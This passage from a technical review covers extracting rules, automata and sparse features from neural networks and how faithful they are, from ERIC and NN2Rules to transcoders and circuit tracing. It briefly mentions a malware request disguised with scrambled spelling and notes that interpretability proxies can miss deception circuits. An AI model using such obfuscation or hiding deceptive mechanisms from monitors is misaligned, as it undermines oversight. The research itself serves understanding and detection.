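3. It turned each path through a tree into a rule, and gave the rule the most common answer among the photographs that reached the end of the path.
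4. It merged rules where it could. For example, "A and B → C" and "A and not B → C" become "A → C".

The result is a logic program. To classify a new photograph, the network runs as usual up to the chosen layer, and the program replaces everything after it. The thirteenth layer gave the best results, with these accuracies on validation photographs, which the team had kept out of training.

| Scenes | Network | Program | Loss in points | Conditions in program |
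|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, highway | 80.8% | 80.7% | 0.1 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 82.5% | 80.0% | 2.5 | 167 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.8% | 89.4% | 5.4 | 127 |
| Desert, highway, street | 84.9% | 78.0% | 6.9 | 194 |
| Desert, driveway, forest | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 | 171 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 82.7% | 73.5% | 9.2 | 176 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.0% | 76.7% | 11.3 | 197 |
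| Forest, highway, street | 86.9% | 71.2% | 15.7 | 185 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 92.9% | 74.9% | 18.0 | 183 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 89.7% | 68.9% | 20.8 | 181 |

The average loss is about 10 points. Townsend and colleagues chose the layer and tree depth that did best on these same photographs, but this hardly made the loss look smaller, because the average on a separate test set was 9.5 points. Three of the four largest losses are in sets that contain both driveways and streets. The shortest of the ten programs was also the most accurate.

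These are losses of accuracy, and the loss of fidelity can be larger. On desert roads, forest roads and highways, the network and the program were right almost equally often, but they could still have disagreed on up to 38.5 per cent of the photographs by making different mistakes. The possible range is narrower for the training photographs, because the networks were right on 97.9 per cent of them on average. The programs were right on 80.6 per cent, so the programs' average fidelity there must have been between 78 and 83 per cent.

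### Tree depth, choice of layer and chaining

Deeper trees improved both accuracy and fidelity but made the program longer. Validation accuracy fell by about 15 points on average across all depths from one to five and all layers from the eighth to the thirteenth, so choosing good settings reduced this loss by about a third.

Later layers generally gave better programs because their filters respond to more abstract features that separate the classes better, and a program that starts later discards less of the network's processing. The tenth layer did better than this trend would suggest. Like the thirteenth, it feeds into a pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area of the image. Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling before quantisation may help.

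The most accurate programs therefore explain the least. A program that starts at the thirteenth layer describes only how the network gets from its last set of filters to an answer, and does not explain any of the convolutional layers. Chaining rules through several layers explains more of the network but lowers accuracy. It also lengthens the program so quickly that the team had to stop splitting a branch when the next split would leave it with less than 10 per cent of its photographs.

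### One extracted rule

The program for desert roads, forest roads and streets has 25 rules. The first is:

LW and not SG → street

LW and SG are two of the 512 filters. To find out what each filter detects, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training photographs that activated it most strongly. LW's showed crowds of people and SG's showed desert with patches of grass, so the team labelled the filters "crowd" and "grass". If a new photograph activates LW above its average but not SG, the program classifies the photograph as "street".

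People and a lack of grass are enough to identify a street here only because the network classifies scenes into just three kinds, and people rarely appear in the other two.

The labels are less certain than the rule. The program gives the same answers whatever anyone calls the filters, so a fidelity score does not test the labels. SG responded most strongly to desert scenes, so it may detect grassy desert rather than grass in general. If so, a street with lawns could satisfy the rule. Another filter responded mostly to forest photographs with no obvious common feature, and the team labelled it "TreesMisc".

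Townsend and colleagues also show three photographs that the network and the program misclassified in the same way. One, of a forest road with few trees and some grass beside it, satisfied a rule that classifies a scene as "desert" if there is grass but no sign of trees. The rule plausibly explains the network's mistake, but three matching errors cannot show that the network made them for the same reasons as the program.

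### Successors to ERIC

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps ERIC's overall design but uses a different algorithm to learn the rules, which first finds a general rule and then learns the exceptions to it. A typical result is "the room is a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless an exception applies". *NeSyFOLD* also automates the labelling by comparing the areas that activate a filter with images in which people have marked every object.

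NeSyFOLD's developers report that it had higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC and a much smaller rule set. ERIC's code is proprietary, so they compared their results with the figures Townsend and colleagues had published for it. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whereas Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on the road scenes, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from a better network. The fidelity comparison also leaves out the two sets of road scenes, because nobody had published ERIC's fidelity on them.

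Fidelity and accuracy generally fell as the number of classes rose. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta explain that the network needs more filters to represent more classes, so treating each filter as either on or off loses more information. All the rule sets did poorly on images of ten kinds of room, but the network itself classified only 70 per cent of those images correctly.

The standard version of NeSyFOLD is post-hoc. A second version first retrains the network for 50 rounds with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly active filters. The retraining made the rule sets considerably smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity.

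Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, argue that Elite BackProp solves only part of the problem. It reduces the number of filters that matter, but their activations are still continuous. Their own method assigns a few filters to each class, sometimes at random, and adds a second goal to training:

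total loss = α × classification loss + β × sparsity loss

The sparsity loss is low when a filter's output is close to 1 for images of its own class and close to 0 for all others, and α and β weight these two goals. After training, the method rounds each output to 0 or 1, which barely changes an output of 0.98 but treats a doubtful 0.55 as a clear 1. The method's accuracy was on average 9 per cent higher than that of NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp, and its rule sets were 53 per cent smaller. Its accuracy also came within 3 per cent of the original network's. These results support the view that quantising after training causes most of the loss.

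*Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers* extends the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Its method trains the network to rely on a few clear concepts and turns these into on-or-off values. The rules serve as the model's final decision layer, and the model's accuracy is 5.14 per cent better than a standard vision transformer's. The two must therefore disagree on some images, so the rules improve on the standard network rather than explain it.

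El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, replace the network altogether, mainly to fit it onto small devices. They train a compact network to copy the original, and give each of its units an adjustable curve instead of the usual fixed one. They place the cuts for the rules where a curve turns from rising to falling, so the cuts reflect what the unit has learned, which an average does not. Using the rules lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

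| Method | What happens to the network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ERIC | Unchanged | Accuracy about 10 points below the network's |
| NeSyFOLD | Unchanged | Higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC, with smaller rule sets |
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | Retraining, so that few filters matter for each class | Smaller rule sets than standard NeSyFOLD, at no cost in accuracy or fidelity |
| Class-specific sparse filters | Training towards on-or-off outputs | Accuracy within 3 per cent of the original network's |
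| Vision transformer version | Training towards sparse concepts, with rules as the last layer | Accuracy 5.14 per cent better than the standard network's |
| Bern2Edge | A smaller network replaces it | Accuracy 1.5 points lower |

Only the first two rows are purely post-hoc. This matters when explaining a network already in use, because retraining produces a different network. Two networks that are each right on 90 per cent of cases can disagree on as many as 20 per cent, so rules that match the retrained network perfectly could have a fidelity of only 80 per cent to the original.

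### Automata from recurrent networks

Researchers have extracted finite automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s. Wang and colleagues divided the activations into cells and recovered the exact automaton in three quarters of their attempts. Kolen objected that this method can fail when nearby activations lead to different later behavior.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, point out that such an automaton is only a separate stand-in for the network. They instead put the discrete values inside a copy of the network, in four steps.

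1. They train an ordinary recurrent network.
2. They train a small extra network, a quantised bottleneck, to rewrite the activations as a list of values that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to rebuild the original activations from the list.
3. They insert the bottleneck into the recurrent network's memory loop, and a second one where it receives its input if the input is continuous. If performance drops, they train the result a little further to match the original network's outputs.
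4. They run it, record every combination of discrete values and every transition between them, and merge equivalent states.

They tested this on the seven languages Wang and colleagues used, with bottlenecks of 8 and 16 values. In 11 of the 14 tests, the final automaton classified every test string correctly. For the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the larger bottleneck produced 316 states, which merged into four, the smallest number possible. With the smaller bottleneck, 115 states remained after merging and accuracy was 96 per cent. Here, coarser quantisation made the explanation both less accurate and much longer, probably because the blurred states no longer matched well enough to merge.

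Koul and colleagues then applied the method to networks that play Atari video games. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score after inserting the bottlenecks | Score after further training | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | – | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | – | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
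| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

The first four games show little or no loss, and the automata revealed things about the networks that were hard to see by watching them play. The Bowling network repeats a fixed sequence of moves whatever is on the screen, while the Pong network uses no memory and chooses each move from the current picture alone. People can read automata of this size, although Koul and colleagues had not yet fully analysed what the discrete states and observations mean in any of the games.

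In Breakout, the discrete version lost almost half the score even at its best. The main cause was poor reconstruction in rare situations. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the discrete version never pressed it. It could have matched the original network on nearly every frame up to that point, so a high average fidelity would not have revealed the problem.

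Errors from the two bottlenecks can also add up. In one artificial task, inserting either bottleneck alone preserved perfect performance, but inserting both reduced it to 98 per cent.

Koul and colleagues could not train a discrete network from scratch to play the Atari games well, and needed a continuous network for it to learn from. This gives some support to training a continuous network first, even when the aim is a discrete model.

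### The finite-state controllers of 2026

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract automata for a different reason, which is to guarantee an expected score. They work on planning tasks in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. A recurrent network can learn to do these tasks well, but its expected score is generally too hard to calculate exactly. Software can calculate the score exactly for a finite-state controller, which is an automaton that chooses actions.

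One of Hudák and colleagues' extraction methods builds on the quantised bottleneck. In that bottleneck, each unit can take three values, so every added unit triples the number of possible memory states. Their method instead fixes the number of states in advance and trains a network to choose among them while imitating the original network's actions.

On seven tasks, controllers with an average of three states came close to the networks' scores. In the three tasks where the score is the probability of reaching a goal, the controllers scored about 0.99 to the networks' 1.00, 0.84 to 0.85, and 0.58 to 0.61. These figures do not measure fidelity directly, because a controller can reach the goal by taking different actions from the network's.

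The losses were larger when one controller had to handle many variants of a task. In a task with 7,056 variants, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues trained an imitating network without the quantised layers, so that its memory stayed continuous, and it performed as well as the original. They conclude that the limit on memory, not the training process, caused the gap. This is more direct evidence than ERIC's results, because ERIC's losses combine the effects of quantisation and the limit on tree depth.

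### Rule lists with perfect fidelity

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that match a network on every possible input. The method requires inputs that fall into categories, so Lal and Mithal divide numerical inputs such as age into three bins before training the network. This binning can lose information and make the network less accurate, but it cannot reduce the fidelity of the rules, because the network also receives only the bins.

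NN2Rules handles hidden units that output a weighted sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the most common design today. It finds the groups of inputs within which a unit always outputs its sum or always outputs 0, and keeps the exact formula for each group instead of reducing the unit to on or off.

Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour and size. After simplification, both hidden units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other. The output unit gives "ripe" if the two activations add up to at least 1. The rule is therefore "ripe if red and medium, or red and big", which is correct for all six combinations of colour and size.

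They then trained networks with nine hidden units on four data sets. The full lists contain every rule that leads to a "yes". The pruned lists keep only those that apply to at least one training case.

| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules in pruned list | Fidelity of pruned list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
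| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

All four full lists have 100 per cent fidelity, but a list of 12,802 rules is too long for anyone to take in. Listing every distinct "yes" case in the income training data would take only 1,793 rules. Some of the extra length arises because the method has to consider the inputs in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones.

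Pruning removes 96 per cent of the rules for income and lowers fidelity by less than one point, but removing only 19 rules for car ratings lowers it by 5.5 points. The last column is more worrying, because people often want an explanation when a network has made a mistake. On two of the data sets, the pruned list matches the network's errors only about half the time, little better than a random guess between "yes" and "no". The deleted rules cover combinations of inputs that were absent from the training data, where a network is more likely to go wrong. The car network was right on 96.2 per cent of test cases, so its figure is based on a small number of errors.

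### Programs from hidden states that are already discrete

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turn recurrent networks into short computer programs. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the hidden activations form tight clusters that could stand for bits (0 or 1) or whole numbers. If they do, a table can describe every step of the network, and MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

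In a network that adds two binary numbers, for example, the activations form four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted program is the column-by-column method that people learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used proof-checking software to confirm that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. This does not prove that the network would also be right on numbers much longer than those in the tests.

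MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. All the networks were also perfectly accurate in testing, so these programs matched them on the test cases. In some of the other tasks, noise blurred the clusters, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted them. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity.

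An extracted program can lose no fidelity and still be hard to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplification step produced a correct program full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. With that step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

### What the lossless cases have in common

In every case without loss, the rules had to distinguish a finite number of situations, and the network behaved the same way throughout each one. This is the condition under which fidelity can reach 100 per cent. In NN2Rules, the inputs guarantee this condition. In MIPS, and in the languages that Koul and colleagues tested, training had already gathered the hidden activations into separate groups. Photographs do not guarantee it, because a filter's activation can take any value over a wide range, and two photographs with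 the same on-off pattern can belong to different classes. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues try to create the condition by training towards on-or-off outputs.

Extracted rules also have to cover every situation that matters. NN2Rules works from the network's weights, so its rules cover input combinations that never appear in the training data. Methods that work from recorded activations can miss rare situations, as the Breakout result shows.

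The lossless cases also involve small networks and tasks with exact rules or few inputs. The networks for NN2Rules had nine hidden units, those for the seven languages had ten, and MIPS needed a memory of at most 81 numbers for any task. These results show that lossless extraction is possible but are weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

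## Simplified features inside language models

The units of a large language model rarely behave like the switches that made lossless extraction possible. Most respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Researchers therefore usually rewrite the activations as a longer list of simpler features before trying to explain the model. This rewriting is approximate, and researchers face the same choice between fidelity and explainability as in rule extraction.

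A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, and the model's final step turns this list into probabilities.

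### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a few active features out of many thousands, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give the formula for a common version:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

- x is the list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction.
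- W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x and adding the constants b_enc gives each feature a strength.
- TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets all the others to 0.
- W_dec holds one pattern of activations per feature. The reconstruction adds up the patterns of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constants b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. It uses no human concepts, so researchers label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

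For example, the French word "banque" might activate a feature for French text at strength 3 and a feature for finance at strength 2. With k = 2, the reconstruction is 3 times the French pattern plus 2 times the finance pattern, plus the constants. If the activations also encoded that the word began a sentence, the reconstruction would omit this information.

A larger k reduces the error but leaves more features to read for every token, and the gains shrink quickly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. With 360 active features per token, spread over 36 layers, 27 per cent of the variation in the MLPs' outputs remained unexplained. Doubling the number of active features lowered this to roughly 25 per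 cent, a relative reduction of about 9 per cent. If each further doubling reduced the error by the same proportion, halving it would take about 200 times as many active features, or some 70,000 per token. This extrapolation is rough because they tested only 5 to 20 features per layer.

Researchers can also increase the number of available features. Doubling it reduced the error by about 11 per cent without increasing the number of features active on each token. But Quirke and colleagues point out that with enough features, every input could have its own, which would make the reconstruction perfect but useless as an explanation.

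A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of one part of the model, usually an MLP, from that part's input. It therefore imitates a step of the computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear shortcut from input to output. These "skip transcoders" were more interpretable than sparse autoencoders for the same loss of performance, so a better design can sometimes increase interpretability without reducing fidelity.

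### Forcing features to be on or off

A feature's label often fits only when the feature is strongly active. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that was strongly active in Python code documentation but weakly active in many other kinds of text. The label "code documentation" leaves out any information that the weak activations carry.

They therefore added a step that sets each of the k remaining strengths to 1. In the "banque" example, French text and finance would both have strength 1. This removes any information hidden in the strengths. It also gives any two inputs with the same active features the same reconstruction, which limits the fidelity of on-or-off rules.

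Quirke and colleagues compared binary and ordinary features on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. To measure fidelity, they replaced the real output with each transcoder's output and recorded how much the model's loss rose. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To measure readability, they used another language model, Llama 3.1.

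1. It read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature.
2. It read 100 more passages, half of which activated the feature, and used the description to pick them out. In a variant, it judged whether a highlighted token activated the feature.
3. The researchers calculated 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct picks, FP the number of wrong picks and FN the number of misses. A perfect score is 1.

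On the smaller model, which has 135 million parameters, the binary features had average scores at least as good as those of ordinary features, but patching them in raised the model's loss more than ordinary features did. The gain in readability vanished when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. In one layer, the most active binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10 per cent. These very active features tended to have low scores.

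Weighting features by how often they are active can greatly change the average score. Suppose nine features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and a tenth feature is active on 51 per cent and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.84. The weighted average, which describes the features a reader would meet in a text, is 0.39.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that because a binary transcoder cannot store extra information in low activation strengths, as an ordinary one can, training may put that information into features that are active very often and match no single concept. They suspect, but say they cannot prove, that it is impossible to divide all of a network's activations into readable features.

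The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. It is indirect because it consists of frequently active, unreadable features appearing where low strengths have disappeared. It is mixed because, in a single run on the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary features stayed ahead even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on highlighted tokens and 0.70 to 0.67 on whole passages. After both versions had received some extra training, the binary version also did better at three of four layers in a test of whether a few features could detect a given concept.

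Readers cannot ignore the features that make no sense. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by score, divided them into groups with equal total activity and switched off one group at a time. Switching off either of two groups with very high scores raised the loss most, but almost all the other groups had about the same effect as each other, whether or not people could understand their features.

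A high score can also be misleading. One feature had a perfect score and a description about searching, but it was inactive on several uses of "search" in the passages that activated it. The test didn't reveal this because its other passages were chosen at random and rarely mentioned searching.

### A binary autoencoder with a different result

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also round features to 0 or 1, but they report no significant loss of information compared with other autoencoders. They do not fix the number of active features. Instead, training adds a penalty in proportion to:

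H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in a batch that turn feature i on. A feature adds most to the penalty if it is on for about 37 per cent of inputs, and nothing if it is always on or always off. A second penalty discourages features whose on-off patterns are correlated. The trained features were rarely on, so this method seems to close the loophole that Quirke and colleagues suspect.

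| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters |
| Measure of lost information | Rise in the model's loss with the features patched in | Error in rebuilding the activations |
| Measure of readability | Telling passages that activate a feature from passages that do not | Share of activating examples that fit the description |
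| Weighted by how often features are active | With and without | No |

The two findings can therefore both be true. A small reconstruction error can raise the loss a lot if later layers depend on the part that is wrong, and a larger error can be harmless if those layers don't use the part it affects.

Even for reconstruction, "no significant loss" seems generous. The binary autoencoder's error was roughly 25 to 100 per cent larger than the TopK autoencoder's in all five layers tested, although some other designs did worse. When Cho and colleagues used four bits per feature instead of one, the error fell by 40 per cent, which suggests that a single bit loses some information. The number of active features also fell, from 5,464 to 2,841. They attribute this to the one-bit version splitting a continuous quantity into several on-off features, which the extra bits join up again.

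Avoiding very busy features also did not make the average feature easier to read. The binary autoencoder found the largest number of active features in four of the five layers, but its average readability score was below the TopK autoencoder's in all five. Cho and colleagues think it picks up complex features that are hard to put into words. A speculative alternative is that the unreadable information spread from a few busy features to many obscure ones.

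### Changing the model itself

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had earlier made features discrete inside the language model, so that the explanation is part of the computation, as in Steerling-8B and weight-sparse networks. They start from a trained model and insert a codebook, a learned list of patterns called codes, after each attention head or MLP. The codebook replaces the activations with the sum of the k codes most similar to them. Each code is either on or off. They then train the whole model further to work with the codes. Performance was significantly worse when they kept the model fixed and trained only the codes.

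The first tests used small models on random walks through 100 numbered states. With one active code at each point, particular codes stood for particular states. Substituting the code for another state made the model predict as if it were there, so the codes helped determine its predictions. But only 64 per cent of this model's moves were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the original. Allowing 128 active codes at each point raised the figure to 96 per cent but left far more codes to read.

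Their largest language model had 410 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Active codes per attention head | Loss | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410 million parameters, codebooks | 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million parameters, codebooks | 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |

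Restricting each head to 8 codes lowered the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues call this degradation modest, and in absolute terms it is, but it is about as large as the degradation from using a model less than half the size.

### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

All these measurements use text similar to what the features came from. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplification that works on familiar inputs still works on new ones. They trained small transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. After "([]{", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}", because "{" is the most recent unclosed bracket.

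The models had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and copies the most information from the tokens whose keys match best. The trained models appeared to use the first layer to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

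Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Projection** reduces each query and key to the few directions that best describe the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as researchers do when they extract automata from recurrent networks.
- **One-hot attention** leaves the queries and keys alone, but makes the head copy only from the single best match.

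They then compared predictions for closing brackets at least 10 places after their opening partners, on sets of 20,000 strings.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Projection and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | 100% | Close match to the original | Close match |
| New structures | Almost 100% | Much poorer match | Close match |
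| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Much poorer match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Four directions were enough for nearly 100 per cent agreement on familiar structures. On new structures, the simplified model made mistakes where the original was still almost always right. Someone who tested only on familiar structures would wrongly conclude that the four directions captured what the head does.

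The likely reason is that the simplified queries and keys kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled well. By contrast, one-hot attention made the model look slightly better at deep nesting than it was.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time by projection and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. Agreement was not clearly different on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about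 which bracket comes next.

The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Reducing one head to 16 directions left agreement on this task at 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But people often want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

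### Replacement models in circuit tracing

In 2024, researchers began using transcoders to trace how a language model reaches a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the approach further in 2025 by training cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's output creates a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

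The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and gave the same top prediction for the next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easy ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7 per cent of tokens for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the prompts came from the paper's own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

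To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the transcoder's error there. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms correct all of the transcoder's mistakes. The result is a graph in which features, error terms and input tokens influence one another and the output. Nobody can interpret the error terms, so two scores measure how much the graph depends on them.

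- Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term.

The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate from step to step, as they do in a chain of extracted rules. Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder for Qwen3-8B averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement on 100 prompts.

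These scores apply to full graphs, which can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Researchers remove the weaker parts of a graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers faced a similar choice with earlier feature graphs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. In that work, removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

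The graphs can also miss the most interesting step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost every node for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues note that the transcoder was likely to do badly on a prompt so far from typical text.

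Even so, several groups have re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original results, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. This matters especially for replacement models, which stand in for a network's inner workings as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the review by Barez and colleagues, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, or miss some that it has. Researchers who find no circuit for deception in a proxy have therefore not shown that the original model has none.

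In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand so that it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. Cutting the link between the layers breaks the real network, so the step missing from the transcoder was essential.

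Training encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features. Once a feature is active in an early layer, its contributions to later layers add little or nothing to the penalty, whereas activating another feature adds more. Lange and colleagues found that nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs of Google's language model Gemma 2 came from the first two layers, while transcoders trained separately for each layer spread it fairly evenly across layers. This is consistent with skipped steps but does not prove them, since nobody knows Gemma 2's true circuits.

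A reader of Lange and colleagues' online post replied that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The team disagreed, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Skipping the step is acceptable if the goal is only to predict outputs, but not if it is to check whether a model really works through a problem in steps.

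A single-layer transcoder can also reproduce a network's outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It normally learned the network's method. But when one list made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised the whole list and produced the whole answer, although the network treats that list like any other. Olah notes that matching a model layer by layer limits how far the two methods can diverge. A cross-layer transcoder loosens that limit because it can cover several steps at once.

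Olah's remedy was to penalise the transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in the inputs differently from the network's. This removed the memorised feature in the toy example. Olah presents the result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match between the responses to be desirable in real models, where some of these responses are side effects of storing many concepts in the same units.

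Ameisen and colleagues also tested their replacement models by altering activations in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders match the original's outputs more often but did slightly worse on this test, so better output fidelity did not make the replacement's internal mechanism more faithful.

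Barez and colleagues recommend a more systematic version of such tests, called interchange interventions. For example, suppose a proxy for the toy loan network implies that unit B records whether an applicant has a guarantor.

1. Run the network on an applicant with a guarantor but no job or missed payment. The score is 0.73, so the network approves the loan.
2. Run it on an applicant with no guarantor, and copy unit B's activation from this run into the first one.
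3. Make the same swap in the proxy, which now predicts a refusal.
4. Check the network's new output. It falls to 0.11, a refusal, as the proxy predicted.

If the network had still approved the loan, the proxy's account of unit B would have been wrong, however well the proxy matched the network on ordinary applicants. Barez and colleagues suggest using the same comparison during training, so that a proxy learns to respond to swaps as the original network does. Each swap tests only one part of the mechanism on one pair of inputs, and a large model has far too many parts and input pairs to test them all. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined, and to report "no deception circuit found" only for that part.

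Their other proposal is to look for a theoretical upper limit on how much a proxy's computation can differ from its target's when the proxy reconstructs the activations to a given accuracy. In Lange and colleagues' example, the proxy reconstructed the activations perfectly but still left out a whole step, so any useful limit would have to depend on more than reconstruction accuracy.

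## How much accuracy explainable architectures cost

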